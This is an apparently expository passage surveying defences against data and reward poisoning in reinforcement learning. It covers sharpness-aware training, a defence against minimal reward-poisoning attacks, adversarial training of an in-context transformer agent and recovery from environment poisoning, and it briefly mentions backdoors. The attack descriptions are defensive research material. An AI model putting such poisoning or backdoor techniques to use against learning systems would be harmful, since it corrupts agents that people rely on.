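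*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) changes how training updates the network's parameters. At each step, the method looks for a small change to the parameters that would increase the error sharply, then uses the gradient at the changed parameters to update the original ones. This favours solutions whose error stays low when the parameters change slightly. The method requires about twice as many gradient calculations as ordinary training.

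The main experiments corrupted 30% of the dataset. The random tests changed the states by random amounts scaled to their normal variation. The adversarial tests used the Q-values of a separately trained baseline agent to find the most damaging changes. These changes are a harder test than random noise, but the attacker did not adapt to the new learning rule or try to evade a filter.

*ADG* reports consistent performance under random and adversarial corruption at different rates. Such results show that an agent can cope with a lot of bad data, but they are weak evidence that it can withstand a patient attacker who knows the learning rule and keeps every change plausible.

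### Working back from the cheapest attack

An attacker who makes the smallest possible changes to rewards also leaves a recognisable pattern. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, use this against the kind of attack that Rakhsha and colleagues call stealthy. They assume that the attacker knows the task and solves

minimise ‖R̂ − R‖, subject to score(π†) ≥ score(π) + ε for every other policy π

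R is the true reward function, R̂ is the poisoned one, π† is the target policy and ε is the required margin. The score is the return multiplied by 1 − γ, which makes it an average reward per step.

In the Safe and Risky task, the true average is 0.5 for Safe and 0.2 for Risky. The attacker needs Risky to lead by a margin of at least 0.1, so the smallest attack that works lowers Safe to 0.3 and raises Risky to 0.4.

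A defender who knows ε can recognise this exact gap. If the attacker took the cheapest route, the true averages must be 0.3 + α for Safe and 0.4 − α for Risky, for some α of zero or more. The defender doesn't know α, but can choose each action half the time:

½ (0.3 + α) + ½ (0.4 − α) = 0.35

The α cancels out, so the agent gets 0.35 whichever rewards are genuine. It would do worse by choosing Risky more often if α were large, or Safe more often if α were zero. Without the defence, the agent would choose Risky and get 0.2.

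In larger tasks, the defender looks for every action that trails the target policy by exactly ε, then solves an optimisation problem with linear constraints. If the assumption holds, the resulting policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards. In a chain of four states, this policy had a true score of 0.03, compared with 0.34 for the best policy. The attacker's policy apparently scored −0.42. (The figure's caption gives −0.42 as the score under the poisoned rewards and 0.11 under the true ones, but the two seem to be swapped, since the same caption describes 0.03 as an improvement.)

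The defence can fail if the attacker changes the rewards slightly more than necessary. Suppose the attacker gives Risky a lead of 0.2, with Safe at 0.25 and Risky at 0.45, while the defender expects a lead of 0.1. No action trails Risky by exactly 0.1, so the defender concludes that the rewards are genuine and chooses Risky. Banihashem and colleagues also give a version for a defender who knows only an upper limit on ε, but the attacker could exceed that limit too.

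The guarantee can also be wrong when the gap is the one the defender expects. If the attacker leaves Safe at 0.5 and raises Risky to 0.6, the gap is 0.1, but a smaller change to the rewards could have produced it. The defender chooses each action half the time and expects an average reward of at least 0.55, but the agent gets 0.35.

The defence does not always help, even against the smallest attack that succeeds. Banihashem and colleagues bound its loss relative to the attacker's policy only under an additional condition, and they show that it can do worse than that policy when the condition fails.

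The defender needs no trusted rewards but must know how the environment works and have the complete poisoned reward function. Estimates from a limited dataset would rarely show an exact gap, so the defender would have to allow some tolerance. The loss of performance on unpoisoned tasks can be small. For example, if Risky really is 0.1 better than Safe, choosing each half the time loses an average of 0.05 per decision.

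### Training against attackers

An agent can also learn to cope with false rewards by encountering them during training. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) applies this approach to a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. The transformer predicts the best next action from a record of past actions and rewards. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new task only through the growing record.

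The attacker falsifies rewards in that record while the agent is in use. This differs from attacking a training dataset, although the agent still learns from poisoned experience.

Sasnauskas and colleagues trained an agent on 200 tasks at once, with a separate attacker for each. In every round, the agent acted in each task and received some false rewards. The attackers then learned to reduce the agent's true rewards, while the agent learned to predict the correct action from a record that included the false ones. This method requires a source of correct actions and clean training environments.

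In the main tests, the agent had five actions with different average rewards and 500 steps to find the best one. The attacker could falsify the reward at 40% of the steps. The table gives the regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. A non-adaptive attacker always changes an action's reward by the same amount, while an adaptive one takes the agent's earlier actions into account. The attackers in the table targeted the adversarially trained agents.

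| Agent | No attack | Non-adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Trained against non-adaptive attackers | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Standard method that trims extreme rewards | 15.8 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

Training against non-adaptive attackers raised regret only slightly when there was no attack, but gave almost no protection against an adaptive attacker. Training against adaptive attackers protected the agent from both kinds, but made its regret on clean rewards much higher. These tests don't cover the worst case, because Sasnauskas and colleagues tested each agent with an attacker trained against a different copy of that agent.

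The training also prepares the agent for attackers who try to do damage, which doesn't necessarily help with other false rewards. When the changes were random, the agent trained against non-adaptive attackers had a regret of 38.7, compared with 31.8 for the trimming method.

Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the agent succeeds partly because it has learned which tasks are plausible. The true averages in these tests always lay between 0 and 1, so a record that implied an average of 3 had to be false. In the two-worlds example, it would help if the agent had learned from similar tasks that Risky rarely averages 0.6. But the agent could then misjudge a genuine task that is unusual.

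Performance depends heavily on having the correct actions in training. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of them with the second-best action, regret rose from 24.2 to 41.2 under attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 without an attack. In a small grid world with two goals, adversarial training lowered the agent's return from 307 to 267 when there was no attack. But under an attack aimed at the ordinary agent, the adversarially trained agent earned 268, compared with 144 for the ordinary agent.

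### Recovering with a few trusted runs

A defender who can't prevent the harm during training may be able to repair it afterwards with a little trusted experience. In *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023) consider an attacker who changes the training environment itself. For example, the attacker might polish the floor where a warehouse robot trains, so that the robot learns to brake for a slippery surface. The robot then learns the wrong policy for the warehouse where it will work, even though every recorded transition is accurate.

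The defence has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** Several robots train separately, and each fits a model of its own environment. A shared server combines what they learn into a starting model that can adapt quickly to a new floor.
2. **Diagnosis.** Before the robot starts work, it completes a few runs in the real warehouse and uses them to adapt the starting model.
3. **Recovery.** The robot uses the adapted model to generate imagined trajectories and improves its policy, or plans directly with the model.

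Xu and colleagues tested this with ten agents in a small grid world, where the attacker changed the height of the terrain. Two runs in the real environment were enough to restore a poisoned agent's performance, but an agent that had to learn its model alone from the same two runs did not recover. The method still worked, though slightly less well, when the attacker had poisoned all ten training environments. Simply averaging the agents' models failed completely in that case. Xu and colleagues also recovered agents in CartPole after an attacker changed the length of the pole.

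Poisoning all ten environments is a milder attack than forging the agents' records. The agents still recorded how their altered environments really behaved, so the server could learn how terrain affects movement. Forged records could teach the server relationships that hold in no environment. Xu and colleagues assume that the server and its communication with the agents are secure.

The method also assumes that the agent knows the reward function or can learn it from its trajectories. Two trusted runs might correct a false belief about the floor, but they contain too few rewards to correct many false rewards.

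A backdoor would be even harder to remove, because the BAFFLE results showed that clean experience does little against it. A robot that plans with the adapted model can avoid relying on its old policy. But one that improves its policy with short imagined trajectories still uses learned Q-values to estimate the return beyond them, and the poisoned data may have distorted those values.
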